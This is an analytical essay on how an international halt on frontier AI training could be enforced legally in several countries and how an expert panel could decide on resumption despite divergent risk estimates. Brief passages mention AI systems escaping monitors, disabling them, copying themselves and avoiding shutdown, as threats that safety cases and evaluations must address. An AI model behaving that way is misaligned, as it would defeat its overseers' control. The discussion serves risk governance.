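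Randolph also had a constitutional worry. If the parties' decisions were law, Congress had either delegated lawmaking to an international body or allowed others to amend a treaty without the president's signature or the Senate's consent. He avoided ruling on this by reading the statute as creating a political commitment, which states enforce through negotiation. A concurring judge, Harry Edwards, stressed that the ruling was narrow. It did not settle whether an international tribunal's judgment would bind American courts.

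The ruling also left open whether Congress may adopt limits that foreign governments have yet to vote on, which is the question that matters most for a halt. In the Clean Air Act, Congress defined the Protocol to include "adjustments", the votes by which states tighten limits on a chemical. The judges didn't have to decide the question because both sides agreed that the exemption decisions weren't adjustments. Congress had been more careful with methyl bromide itself, tying the phase-out to the Protocol's schedule as it stood on 21 October 1998.

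### What Congress could delegate now

In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court took a similar view of a judgment by an international court. The International Court of Justice had ruled that the US must reconsider the convictions of 51 Mexicans because the authorities hadn't told them of their right to contact their consulate. President George W. Bush instructed state courts to comply. Texas refused in the case of José Medellín, a convicted murderer, and the justices sided with Texas, six to three. Under the UN Charter each member "undertakes to comply" with the international court's decisions, which Chief Justice Roberts read as a promise of future political action and not as an order to judges. The Court also held that the president couldn't turn the judgment into domestic law by himself. Congress could have done so but didn't, and Texas executed Medellín that August.

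A president who supported a halt would therefore need a statute to enforce the body's decisions, unless the treaty clearly gave them domestic force. A developer could then argue that Congress had given away its lawmaking power, which the nondelegation doctrine forbids. The doctrine has very rarely stopped Congress. Judges ask only whether Congress supplied an "intelligible principle" to guide whoever receives the power, and the Supreme Court kept that test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The case concerned fees that telephone companies pay to subsidise service in rural and poor areas. The majority found that Congress had made the general policy and its boundaries clear enough, although it had set no maximum fee.

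A few years earlier, five justices had seemed ready to replace the test with a stricter one. Hickman, Pierce and Walker (2026) think this effort is weakening (*Summer 2026 Update*, a supplement to their administrative law casebook). But the majority repeated that Congress must give more guidance when a decision affects the whole economy, as a decision about frontier AI might. An instruction to resume training once a system has passed listed tests would be easier to defend than one to resume when the risk is acceptable.

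Courts might let Congress delegate more freely in foreign policy. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in a separate opinion, quoted in Libertarian Guide's *Justice Kavanaugh Lays Out His Roadmap In FCC. v. Consumers’ Research*, that the nondelegation doctrine has played an "even more limited role" in national security and foreign affairs because the president has constitutional powers of his own there. This reasoning would help defend a law that let the president decide when to end the halt, but it would help much less if Congress gave the decision to scientists in another country, who have no such powers.

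*Consumers' Research* also dealt with a private company that prepares the figures behind the telephone fees. The Supreme Court held that private bodies may make recommendations as long as these can't take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given". A judge might well apply the same reasoning to an international body, even though it isn't a private company. An American official could then approve the body's decisions year after year without making the arrangement unlawful.

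Letting a recommendation take effect through government silence would be riskier. The telephone fee takes effect if the agency does nothing for 14 days after publishing it, but the majority stressed that the agency has already reviewed the figures by then. A presumptive recommendation that became American law merely because nobody in Washington had objected might get no such review.

Direct orders to companies would be riskier still. Hickman and colleagues describe a 2026 ruling by the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, about a private authority that polices horse racing. The judges objected that the authority could investigate, search and penalise people without the approval of the agency meant to supervise it, and they found that reviewing the penalties afterwards was not enough. Under the MIRI agreement, the technical body could order an American developer to pause a run. A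 developer that objected would probably cite this case, so the safest approach would be for an American official to issue the order.

### The president controls the official who approves

That official would answer to the president. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six Supreme Court justices held that the president may remove members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The Commission writes binding rules and enforces them against companies, which the majority considered executive power. They overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had protected such commissioners. The Federal Reserve kept its protection because of its roots in the early national banks, a history an AI agency would not have.

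Congress could create an expert commission to approve resumption, but probably couldn't stop a president from firing members who disagreed with him. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that Congress could still require a quorum, or a supermajority that includes a commissioner from the other party. A president in a hurry to resume would then have to replace several commissioners and get the Senate to confirm the new ones. But a president who wanted to prolong the halt could leave the seats empty.

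A developer could also use *Slaughter* to challenge the international body itself, arguing that its members exercised executive power over Americans without answering to the president, who could neither appoint nor remove most of them. The ruling concerned American officials and didn't address this argument. The argument would be weaker if the body only made findings and American officials enforced the consequences.

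### How worried should Americans be about delegating abroad?

The legal scholar Julian Ku warned in 2000 that international organisations were acquiring federal powers without the checks that apply to federal agencies. In 2003 Curtis Bradley raised similar concerns about accountability. Americans can't vote out a foreign expert the way they can vote out a Congress that passes a bad law, and a treaty body can change the rules without going back to the Senate. Bradley proposed that courts presume the decisions of international bodies have no direct effect in American law, and the results in *NRDC* and *Medellín* fit his proposal.

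Other scholars think the danger is small. Andrew Guzman and Jennifer Landsidle argued in *The Myth of International Delegation* (2008) that the US has given international bodies very little power to bind it without its consent. Most of these bodies advise, settle disputes or administer rules that states have already accepted. Congress can also take the power back, because a later statute overrides an earlier treaty in American courts. Where a body's decision has domestic force, it is because Congress passed a law.

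This fairly describes most existing delegation, but giving a body binding authority over frontier AI would delegate much more power than Guzman and Landsidle had in mind. Congress could revoke that power, but it couldn't recall a model that the body had already let someone train. The point about statutes is more useful, because the statute's wording would largely determine what a court could do.

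### A developer goes to court

Suppose the US joins a halt, Congress forbids training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and an American developer wants to train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP. Congress could set the statutory limit at whatever the treaty body decides in future, or have the Commerce Department adopt each of the body's changes as a regulation.

Under the statute that incorporates future decisions, the body might raise the limit to 10²⁵ and the developer might begin training. If a president who opposed the increase sued the developer, it would argue that the body had lifted the ban. The court would start with the statute's wording, as the D.C. Circuit did in *NRDC*. If Congress had clearly included the body's future decisions, the judges could not avoid the constitutional question. If they found the delegation unlawful, they would have to decide how much of the statute survives. The limit would stay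 at 10²⁴, and the developer would lose, if Congress would have preferred a ban the body could not lift to no ban at all.

If the body refuses to raise the limit, the developer could argue that foreigners are deciding whether an American company may do business. The government could reply that Congress wrote the ban and chose the limit, and that the refusal left both unchanged. It could also cite *The Brig Aurora* (1813), where the Supreme Court upheld a law that made trade restrictions depend on the president's finding that Britain or France had stopped interfering with American shipping. A certification trigger works similarly, except that an international body would make the finding. If a court struck down the trigger, the developer might be left with a permanent ban.

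A developer challenging the ban in an American court would have a much stronger case if the ban expired after five years unless the body extended it. After that, a training run would be illegal only because of the body's vote, so the body would in effect have made a new law against Americans. The same problem arises if the body lowers the training compute limit to 10²³ FLOP. A statute with a permanent ban that the body can lift is therefore legally safer in the United States than one with a temporary ban that the body can extend. But governments may be more willing to sign up to a temporary ban. Drafters could avoid the legal problem by having Congress vote on each extension, but then the expert body would no longer control how long the halt lasts.

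If the statute requires the Commerce Department to adopt each change, a court would look mainly at what the department did. It would ask whether Congress had given enough guidance, whether officials had considered the evidence and explained their decision, and probably whether they could have rejected the change. The arrangement would be much easier to defend if they could, but other governments would then worry that the US might reject a decision it had promised to accept.

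If the body refused to raise the limit, the department would have nothing new to adopt, and the old regulation would stay in force. The developer could ask the department to loosen it, but courts seldom overturn an agency's refusal to write a new rule. If the body raised the limit and the department didn't act, the developer could ask a judge to order the department to adopt the change. The developer's case would be strong if Congress wrote that the department "shall" adopt the change, and weak if it wrote "may".

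People who opposed resumption would have trouble even getting a court to hear their case, because American courts require a plaintiff to show an actual or imminent injury. NRDC lost its first attempt for this reason. On rehearing, the EPA's expert estimated that the agency's rule gave each person a lifetime risk of nonfatal skin cancer of about 1 in 129,000, while an industry expert put it at 1 in 200,000. NRDC had almost half a million members, so the judges expected two to four of them to get cancer and let the case go ahead. Opponents of a training run would have no such figures, whereas a developer could easily show how much money the halt was costing it.

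Timing would also favour the developer. A trial judge can suspend a rule while a case continues, and the training run might need only about two weeks, so the developer could finish before a higher court restored the ban. Congress could guard against this by sending all challenges to one court and forbidding interim orders. It did something similar for wartime price controls in 1942, and the Supreme Court accepted the scheme.

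### The European Union

The European Union (EU) has its own rule against delegating wide discretion, which comes from a 1958 ruling by the European Court of Justice. The executive of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the EU, had let private bodies run a scheme that subsidised imported scrap metal. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged the bill it received. The court ruled that the executive could delegate clearly defined powers that it could supervise, but not discretion wide enough to amount to making economic policy.

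The EU's Court of Justice relaxed its limits on delegating power to agencies in 2014, when it rejected a British challenge to a power of the European Securities and Markets Authority. In an emergency, this agency can ban short selling, in which traders sell borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply. Britain argued that the agency had too much discretion. The judges upheld the power because the agency had to find a threat to the markets and show that national regulators hadn't dealt with it adequately. Its bans were also temporary and open to court review. So an expert agency may forbid something across the EU if legislators have defined the conditions closely enough.

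A certification trigger would probably pass this test, but a general power to decide how much risk Europeans should accept might not. It is less clear whether the same limits apply to bodies created by treaty with countries outside the EU. The court considered such a body in a 1977 opinion on a planned fund for inland shipping, but left the question open because the treaty defined the body's powers so tightly.

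Once the EU has validly joined a treaty, its courts are more willing than American courts to enforce the decisions of a treaty body. In 1990 the Court of Justice held that Turkish workers could rely directly on clear decisions by a council set up under an agreement with Turkey. A European developer might also be able to rely on a clear decision to raise the limit on training. But member states remain responsible for national security, so many of them would probably have to join the halt separately.

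### Germany and France

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, expressly allows parliament to transfer sovereign powers to international organisations. The Federal Constitutional Court has set limits on this, mostly in cases about the EU. In 1993 it required that parliament be able to foresee which powers it is handing over, and in 2009 it ruled that Germany may not let an outside body decide how far that body's powers extend. A treaty that lets experts raise or lower a compute limit could meet these conditions, but one that lets them regulate whatever they later consider dangerous probably couldn't.

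Under German constitutional law, making a public body independent of politicians needs a specific justification, because voters must be able to hold someone responsible for its decisions. Germany's Constitutional Court accepted an independent European Central Bank in 1993, partly because experience suggested that independent central banks protect the value of money better than politicians do. In 2019 it accepted independent European bodies that oversee banks, but only on a narrow reading of their powers. Supporters of an independent AI body couldn't point to a record like that of central banks.

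Germany's Constitutional Court has allowed large delegations in security matters. In 1984 it rejected a challenge to American nuclear missiles on German soil, although the American president would decide on their use, reasoning that parliament had already approved membership of NATO. But the court also reserves the right to object later. In 2020 it ruled that the European Central Bank had exceeded its powers by buying government bonds without properly explaining why the effects were proportionate. The bank supplied more documents and the purchases continued.

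In France, the government can ask the Constitutional Council to examine a treaty before ratification. If the Council finds that the treaty affects the "essential conditions for the exercise of national sovereignty", France must amend its constitution before joining. The Council applied this test in 1997 to a treaty that would let EU states move decisions on asylum and immigration from unanimity to majority voting. In 1999 it objected that the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court could carry out some investigations on French soil without French officials. An AI treaty with majority votes or independent inspectors could face the same objections. France amended its constitution both times, so the test slows delegation but does not rule it out.

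The Council also considers whether France can leave a treaty. In 2005 it examined two treaties that abolish the death penalty. It approved the one that France could later renounce, but required a constitutional amendment for the other, which had no exit. The MIRI agreement lets a state withdraw, but only after the state gives up its large clusters of AI chips. French judges would have to decide whether France would still be free to leave under that condition.

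### China

China's government would face fewer legal obstacles. Under the constitution, the State Council, China's cabinet, concludes treaties. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the legislature's permanent body, decides whether to ratify the important ones, and the president then formally ratifies them. A 1990 law on treaty procedure requires this step for several kinds of treaty, including those that conflict with existing Chinese law. The Standing Committee also interprets the constitution, and no court can strike down a treaty it has approved. In practice, the Communist Party's leaders would decide.

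China's constitution doesn't specify what force treaties have in court, so a halt would probably need domestic legislation there too. A 2023 law on foreign relations requires China to carry out its treaties in good faith, but also forbids applying them in ways that harm its sovereignty, security or public interests. Officials could use that exception to reject almost any decision by the expert body.

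China has accepted binding decisions in some areas and refused them in others. It joined the World Trade Organization in 2001 and has changed some of its rules after losing cases there. In 2016 a tribunal ruled against its claims in the South China Sea, and China declared the ruling null and void, although it had ratified the convention under which the tribunal acted. A decision on frontier AI would affect China's security far more than most trade disputes do.

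American negotiators might worry that nobody inside China could make its leaders keep their promise. Chinese negotiators would worry that an American judge could allow one company to resume training even if the president kept every promise.

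## How could a panel decide when AI researchers disagree about catastrophe?

A government with the legal power to follow an expert body still needs that body to reach a decision. AI researchers disagree so much about the chance of catastrophe that a panel's decision on Canada's request could depend on who its members were and how it combined their estimates.

### How far apart researchers are

The research project AI Impacts regularly surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences and journals. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, reports the latest results, from answers given in December 2024. AI Impacts asked how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press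 report. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Respondents also disagreed about which pace of AI development would make them most optimistic, with 34% choosing a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one.

In the 2023 survey, answers to the extinction question ranged from 0% to 100%, as *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) notes.

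The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of 339 experts. In the institute's May and June 2026 survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the panel estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert gave 2% if AI progress up to 2030 was slow, and 10% if it was rapid. Two members of an expert body could therefore disagree about the danger mainly because they expected different rates of progress.

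Those figures are medians, which hide how much the experts differed. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports the experts' forecasts of whether AI would, by 2040, solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems. A quarter of the experts gave a probability of 81%, and another quarter gave only 30%.

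Some of the most worried researchers have worked at the leading companies. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about 50%, according to *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* on the Czech site SMARTmania.

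Others doubt that such estimates are meaningful. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be falsifiable. In the same article, Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon University, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, argues that making a deadly virus takes so many steps in the right order that an attempt would probably fail. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of extinction within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, but even he added that "nobody knows how to estimate it" (International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). A panel that combined its members' probabilities would have trouble including someone who refused to give one.

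### Months of argument changed few minds

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to find out whether people who disagree about catastrophic risks could persuade each other. About half of the 169 forecasters were superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record on short-term questions, and the rest were specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease. They first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of specialists, then in mixed teams, and finally studied other teams' arguments. The institute offered prizes for accuracy and for persuasive explanations.

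The two groups remained far apart. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13%, while the experts put it at 12%. For extinction, the figures were 0.38% and 3%.

The institute followed this in 2023 with a smaller project, an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics spent weeks reading and debating. At the end, the median worried participant still put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the median sceptic at 0.12%.

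The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But they expected the answer to narrow the gap between the two sides, roughly twenty percentage points, by only about one point. A halt would give them time to wait for this finding, but they would still be almost as far apart.

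They disagreed less about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried participants 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years. Much of their dispute was apparently about how soon the danger would arrive. An AI panel could learn something about the timing from the rate of progress, but a sceptic who expects trouble in 300 years would still see little reason to refuse Canada today.

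New evidence doesn't always lead researchers to agree either. CNA reported that after the security incidents of 2026, Hinton and Bengio called for international oversight, while LeCun blamed poor engineering.

### Drafting, Delphi and voting

Climate scientists who disagree still write joint reports for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body, using standard terms to express uncertainty in their findings. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "unlikely" at most 33% and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%. A separate scale, from very low to very high confidence, reflects how good the evidence is and how far it agrees. Governments then approve the summary line by line.

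An AI panel could use the same terms, but they might hide how much its members disagree about the size of the risk. An expert who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and another who puts it at 0.1% could both sign a statement that catastrophe is "unlikely", with low confidence. The council of states would still not know whether the risk from Canada's training run was 20% or 0.1%.

Line-by-line approval helps governments accept a report, but it takes time and lets them soften it. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) recommends that the UN produce a broad report of this kind over several years. It also recommends that independent scientists separately assess the risks of advanced AI every year, because a process that includes all governments would be too slow for such a fast-moving field.

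In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, then answer again, usually over two or three rounds. Anonymity lets them change their minds without embarrassment and makes it harder for a famous colleague to dominate. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts assessed 24 AI risks in late 2025. They judged 18 of the risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030 if developers and governments carried on as usual, but only five if pragmatic safeguards were adopted.

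The Delphi study's estimates are higher than the Forecasting Research Institute's, whose median expert gave at most a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, but the two defined catastrophe differently. The Delphi study also counted financial losses above $100 billion, while the institute's question required the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity. A panel would have to define catastrophe before debating its probability. More rounds wouldn't necessarily produce agreement, since the tournament's four stages didn't.

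The members could also vote, and those who lost could publish their reasons, as judges do. Suppose nine experts vote on whether Canada's run carries less than a 1% risk. The council gets a clear answer, and Canada's laboratory can learn from the dissents what evidence might persuade the members who wrote them. But a vote gives the same weight to a member who thinks the risk is 0.9% as to one who thinks it is one in a million. Any government that disliked the decision could also use a narrow result, like the reported nine to six in the WHO's mpox committee, to argue against it.

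### Two ways to average

Suppose a panel has just two members, who put the chance of catastrophe at 20% and 0.1%. The simplest way to combine their estimates is to average the probabilities:

(20% + 0.1%) ÷ 2 = 10.05%

The other common method averages log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that:

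log-odds = ln[p ÷ (1 − p)]

The log odds are ln(0.2 ÷ 0.8), or −1.39, for the first expert and ln(0.001 ÷ 0.999), or −6.91, for the second. The average is −4.15, which converts back to odds of about 1 to 63, or a probability of 1.6%.

For the same two experts, the first method gives an answer more than six times as high as the second. If the states had decided to accept a risk of up to 5%, Canada would lose under the first method and win under the second.

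Averaging probabilities makes sense if one of the two experts has the right picture of AI and the panel can't tell which. The risk then has a 50% chance of being 20% and a 50% chance of being 0.1%, which averages to about 10%. Averaging log-odds makes more sense if both experts are making rough guesses from similar evidence, and each could be wrong by a large factor in either direction. Satopää and colleagues found in 2014 that a version of this method did well on geopolitical questions, but forecasters soon learned the answers to those.

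The two methods also reward different kinds of exaggeration. If the sceptic says one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the average of the probabilities barely moves, but the log-odds result falls from 1.6% to 0.05%. A member who says 0% brings the log-odds result to zero, unless another member says 100%, which leaves the formula with no answer. With simple averaging, a member who wants the halt to continue gains most by naming a very high number. In a panel of ten where nine members say 0.1%, one who says 90% raises the average to about 9%.

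For a resumption decision, averaging probabilities is probably the better default because it gives real weight to the possibility that the more worried expert is right. Choosing this method is partly a judgment about which mistake would be worse, so the states should make that choice themselves, before they know how the experts will answer.

### Weighting experts by their track record

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to the judgments of experts who do better on test questions. Scientists have used it to assess the danger from the volcano on the Caribbean island of Montserrat.

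The organiser first writes calibration questions, often about ten, whose answers the organiser knows or will soon learn but the experts do not. Each expert gives a low, a middle and a high value for each question. The true answer should fall below the low value 5% of the time, below the middle value half the time and above the high value 5% of the time.

The organiser then calculates how likely a perfectly calibrated expert would be to do at least as badly. Suppose an expert named Anna gives ranges for ten questions. Of the ten true answers, one falls below her low value, four fall between her low and middle values, four between her middle and high values, and one above her high value. Her calibration score is 0.83. A second expert, Boris, gives ranges that are too narrow, so three true answers fall below his low value, two between his low and middle values, two between his middle and high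 values, and three above his high value. His score is about 0.002.

Experts also get a score for precision, because someone who always gives very wide ranges is rarely wrong but tells the panel little. The organiser multiplies the calibration and precision scores to get each expert's weight, and can exclude experts whose calibration falls below a set level. Even if Boris scored twice as high as Anna on precision, he would get less than a two-hundredth of her weight.

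Cooke designed the method for uncertain quantities, but a panel could apply the weights to probabilities too. If Anna said 20% and Boris 0.1%, the weighted average would be 19.9%. If Anna said 0.1% and Boris 20%, it would be about 0.2%. A few calibration questions could therefore decide Canada's request. That would be reasonable only if doing well on them showed that someone was also better at judging the chance of an AI catastrophe.

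The 2022 forecasting tournament is one of the few tests of whether a panel could settle this disagreement by giving more weight to accurate forecasters. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that it could already score. Participants' accuracy on these had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks, so weighting by accuracy would not have shown which side to believe about extinction.

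The choice of calibration questions could also favour one side. The tournament's specialists predicted AI progress better than superforecasters did. They gave an average probability of 24.6% to the results AI systems achieved on four mathematics and language tests, while superforecasters gave 9.7%. But superforecasters came closer on the cost of green hydrogen and on how much carbon dioxide companies would capture from the air. A panel that used only AI questions would probably give more weight to the specialists, who were also more worried about extinction. AI questions seem more relevant, but predicting a test score takes different knowledge from predicting whether people could stop a system that had escaped their control.

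Volcanologists have many past eruptions to learn from, but nobody has seen an AI system cause a global catastrophe. A panel could still use calibration questions to identify members who were badly overconfident about things it could check. It would have much less reason to rely on the results when judging how dangerous unprecedented systems are.

### Asking a narrower question

The states could avoid much of this disagreement by asking the panel whether a laboratory had passed a named test, or whether its safety case was sound, rather than asking for the overall probability of catastrophe. The expert who puts that probability at 20% and the one who puts it at 0.1% might well agree on the answer.

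A panel would do better to examine a safety case claim by claim. Suppose Canada's laboratory argues that its monitors catch every attempt by the model to escape, that its testers found everything the model can do, and that the model can't disable the monitors. The experts might accept the first and third claims but disagree about the second. Researchers would then know what to work on, and the states what they were arguing about. But a panel that approved every claim separately could still approve a weak case. If each of the three claims has a 95% chance of being true, and the claims are independent, there is about a one-in-seven chance that at least one is false.

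Finke suggests an even more exact option, in which the states could list problems that a laboratory must solve, as mathematicians did with the Millennium Prize Problems, and ask the experts to check the solutions. For example, the laboratory might have to prove mathematically that its system could not produce certain harmful outputs. Experts with opposite views about extinction should be able to agree on whether a proof is correct. But many developers treat provably safe AI as unachievable. If they are right, this condition would make the halt permanent.

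The answers to narrow questions may have little to do with why the experts disagree. In the 2022 tournament, the forecasters most and least worried about AI gave fairly similar answers to many short-term questions but very different ones about extinction. A member might certify that Canada's model had passed every test and still expect a more capable one to escape. If the treaty requires members to report only on the tests, the council may never hear that warning.

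Experts could publish their own estimates of the overall risk along with the certificate, but these would have no legal effect. The states would then learn if, say, four of the nine experts who certified the result still opposed the increase.

### Who counts as an expert?

The choice of experts can matter as much as the formula. AI Impacts invited nearly 20,000 researchers from six conferences and journals to its latest survey, and about a tenth replied. Portfolio reports that staff of the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less of their research. These employees may know the newest systems best, but they also have the most to gain from a decision to resume.

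Critics suspect that worried researchers are more likely to answer these surveys. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in 2023 because he thought many of the questions assumed an "AI-doomer" perspective. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that its invitations didn't mention risk, and that respondents who had hardly thought about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5% as everyone else. This is good evidence that committed campaigners didn't produce the 2023 result, but it doesn't address Dietterich's complaint about the wording.

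In the 2023 survey, researchers who had done their undergraduate studies in Asia were less likely to respond than others, and their median estimate of the risk was higher. A panel drawn mainly from American and European universities might therefore be less cautious than one with more Asian members.

Recruiting people who study catastrophic risk professionally would probably raise the estimates much further. In a February 2026 survey of 59 leaders and thinkers in that community, the median estimate was 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. They know the arguments well, but many of them chose the work because the arguments had already convinced them. In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that has long taken AI risk seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts may still be right, but their agreement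 is weaker evidence than agreement among people who had reached the same view separately.

Suppose the panel has nine members, each of whom says either 20% or 0.1%. Replacing one worried expert with a sceptic changes the result as follows:

| Rule | Five say 20%, four say 0.1% | Four say 20%, five say 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 20% | 0.1% |
| Average probability | 11.2% | 8.9% |
| Average log-odds | 2.1% | 1.2% |

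The median usually protects a group's estimate from one extreme member, and in the tournament it was considerably more accurate than individual forecasters. But in a panel split into two camps, one appointment can change the median by a factor of 200. The averages change much less. If the limit on acceptable risk were 5%, replacing one expert would reverse the decision only under the median, although the two averages would still lead to different decisions.

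The states could agree to use more than one rule. If both averages were below the limit, and stayed there when any single member was left out, the panel could report that its conclusion didn't depend on the formula or on any one appointment. If the averages fell on opposite sides of the limit, as they would here, the decision could go back to the states along with the individual estimates. That might happen often at first. Finke expects that American and Chinese experts surveyed today about AI risks and how to address them would give many contradictory answers, with no clear majority, but he thinks their views will converge as the risks become more apparent.

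## Would an expert body ever allow training to resume?

Even if a panel agreed on the size of the risk, its members might protect themselves by refusing Canada's request. If they allow a training run that ends in disaster, everyone will know who approved it. If they refuse a run that would have been safe, some medicines may arrive later and some businesses may never start, but the people who lose out will probably never know. Blame asymmetry means that a regulator gets more blame for permitting something harmful than for forbidding something safe.

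Suppose that wrongly resuming training would cost society 100 and wrongly waiting would cost 20. If p is the chance that resuming causes the harm, resuming is the better choice when

p × 100 < (1 − p) × 20

which holds when p is below 20 ÷ 120, or 16.7%. Now suppose the panel's members feel the full cost of wrongly resuming but only a tenth of the cost of wrongly waiting. They weigh 100 against 2, and demand a chance of harm below 2 ÷ 102, or about 2%.

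If the real chance is 10%, society's expected loss is 10 from resuming and 18 from waiting, so training should resume. But the panel feels only 1.8 of the loss from waiting, so it refuses, even if its members are honest and judge the risk correctly.

### Thalidomide and the 1962 drug law

Most of the research on this problem concerns the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. In the early 1960s, Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, blocked the sedative thalidomide because the manufacturer had tested it inadequately. Seidman recounts in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* that the drug caused severe birth defects in Europe and that President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal. An official would probably not receive a medal from a president for approving a good drug a year early.

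Until 1962, a company could sell a new drug unless the FDA objected to its safety within a fixed period of at most 180 days. After the thalidomide disaster, Congress required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and to wait for the FDA's approval before selling it, however long that took.

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, tried to measure the new law's effects. Companies had introduced about 42 new chemical compounds a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman modeled the earlier numbers using the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the stock of existing drugs. The model predicted about 41 a year if the law had not changed, so he attributed the whole drop to the law. He concluded that patients lost far more from missing good drugs than they saved by not buying useless ones, and that the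 net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10% tax on drug purchases.

Critics have questioned both halves of this calculation. In 1978, Henry Grabowski and colleagues compared the US with Britain and found that the productivity of drug research had fallen in both countries, though much further in the US. This suggests the law caused only part of the US decline. Peltzman inferred that doctors had wasted little money on useless drugs before 1962, because demand for new drugs held up four years after their launch. But doctors may not have noticed which drugs were useless, since, as Seidman points out, they learn little from experience without large controlled experiments.

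Peltzman measured the effect of a whole law, including the expense of the trials it required. So even if he was right about the cost, his study doesn't show how much officials' fear of blame added to it.

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has studied that fear more directly, and he explains much of the FDA's behaviour by its concern for its reputation. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) notes that some errors are easier to observe than others, and that an agency has to protect a long-term reputation for expertise as well as a short-term one for prompt action. In earlier work, Carpenter found that the FDA approved drugs faster when the disease had wealthy patient groups and plenty of press coverage. Patients who know what they are waiting for can press a regulator to decide sooner.

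The same thing happened with COVID-19 vaccines, when newspapers printed the number of deaths every day. *Peltzman Revisited* estimates that accelerated approval in 2020 brought unprecedented net benefits. Under an AI halt, few patients could organise in this way, because nobody would know which disease a larger model might have helped to cure. The companies that wanted to train the model could still organise.

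### How strict should a drug regulator be?

Under the FDA's usual statistical standard, a drug that doesn't work has at most a 2.5% chance of passing its trial. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) estimates that, to minimise total harm to patients, the limit should be between 23.9% and 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, and between 1.2% and 1.5% for prostate cancer.

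*Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), an earlier version of the study, gives results for 25 diseases. It scores each disease's severity from 0 to 1, based on the death and disability it causes among patients, and scores the harm from a drug's side effects at 0.07. For pancreatic cancer, rejecting a good drug therefore does about ten times as much harm per patient as approving a useless one. The paper also assumes that, before a trial starts, the drug has an even chance of working.

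| Disease | Severity | Best limit on the chance that a useless drug passes |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

The usual 2.5% is too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases and too lenient for the other five. Blame asymmetry would make a regulator too strict about all of them, so it can't be the whole explanation. Montazerhodjat and Lo trace the convention to manufacturing. An AI treaty that set one acceptable level of risk for every request might likewise block a single supervised run of great medical value, yet allow the general limit to rise tenfold for little benefit.

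### What deadlines did to drug reviews

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees, and in return the agency accepted deadlines for its reviews. The deadlines are now six months for the most urgent drugs and ten for most others. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

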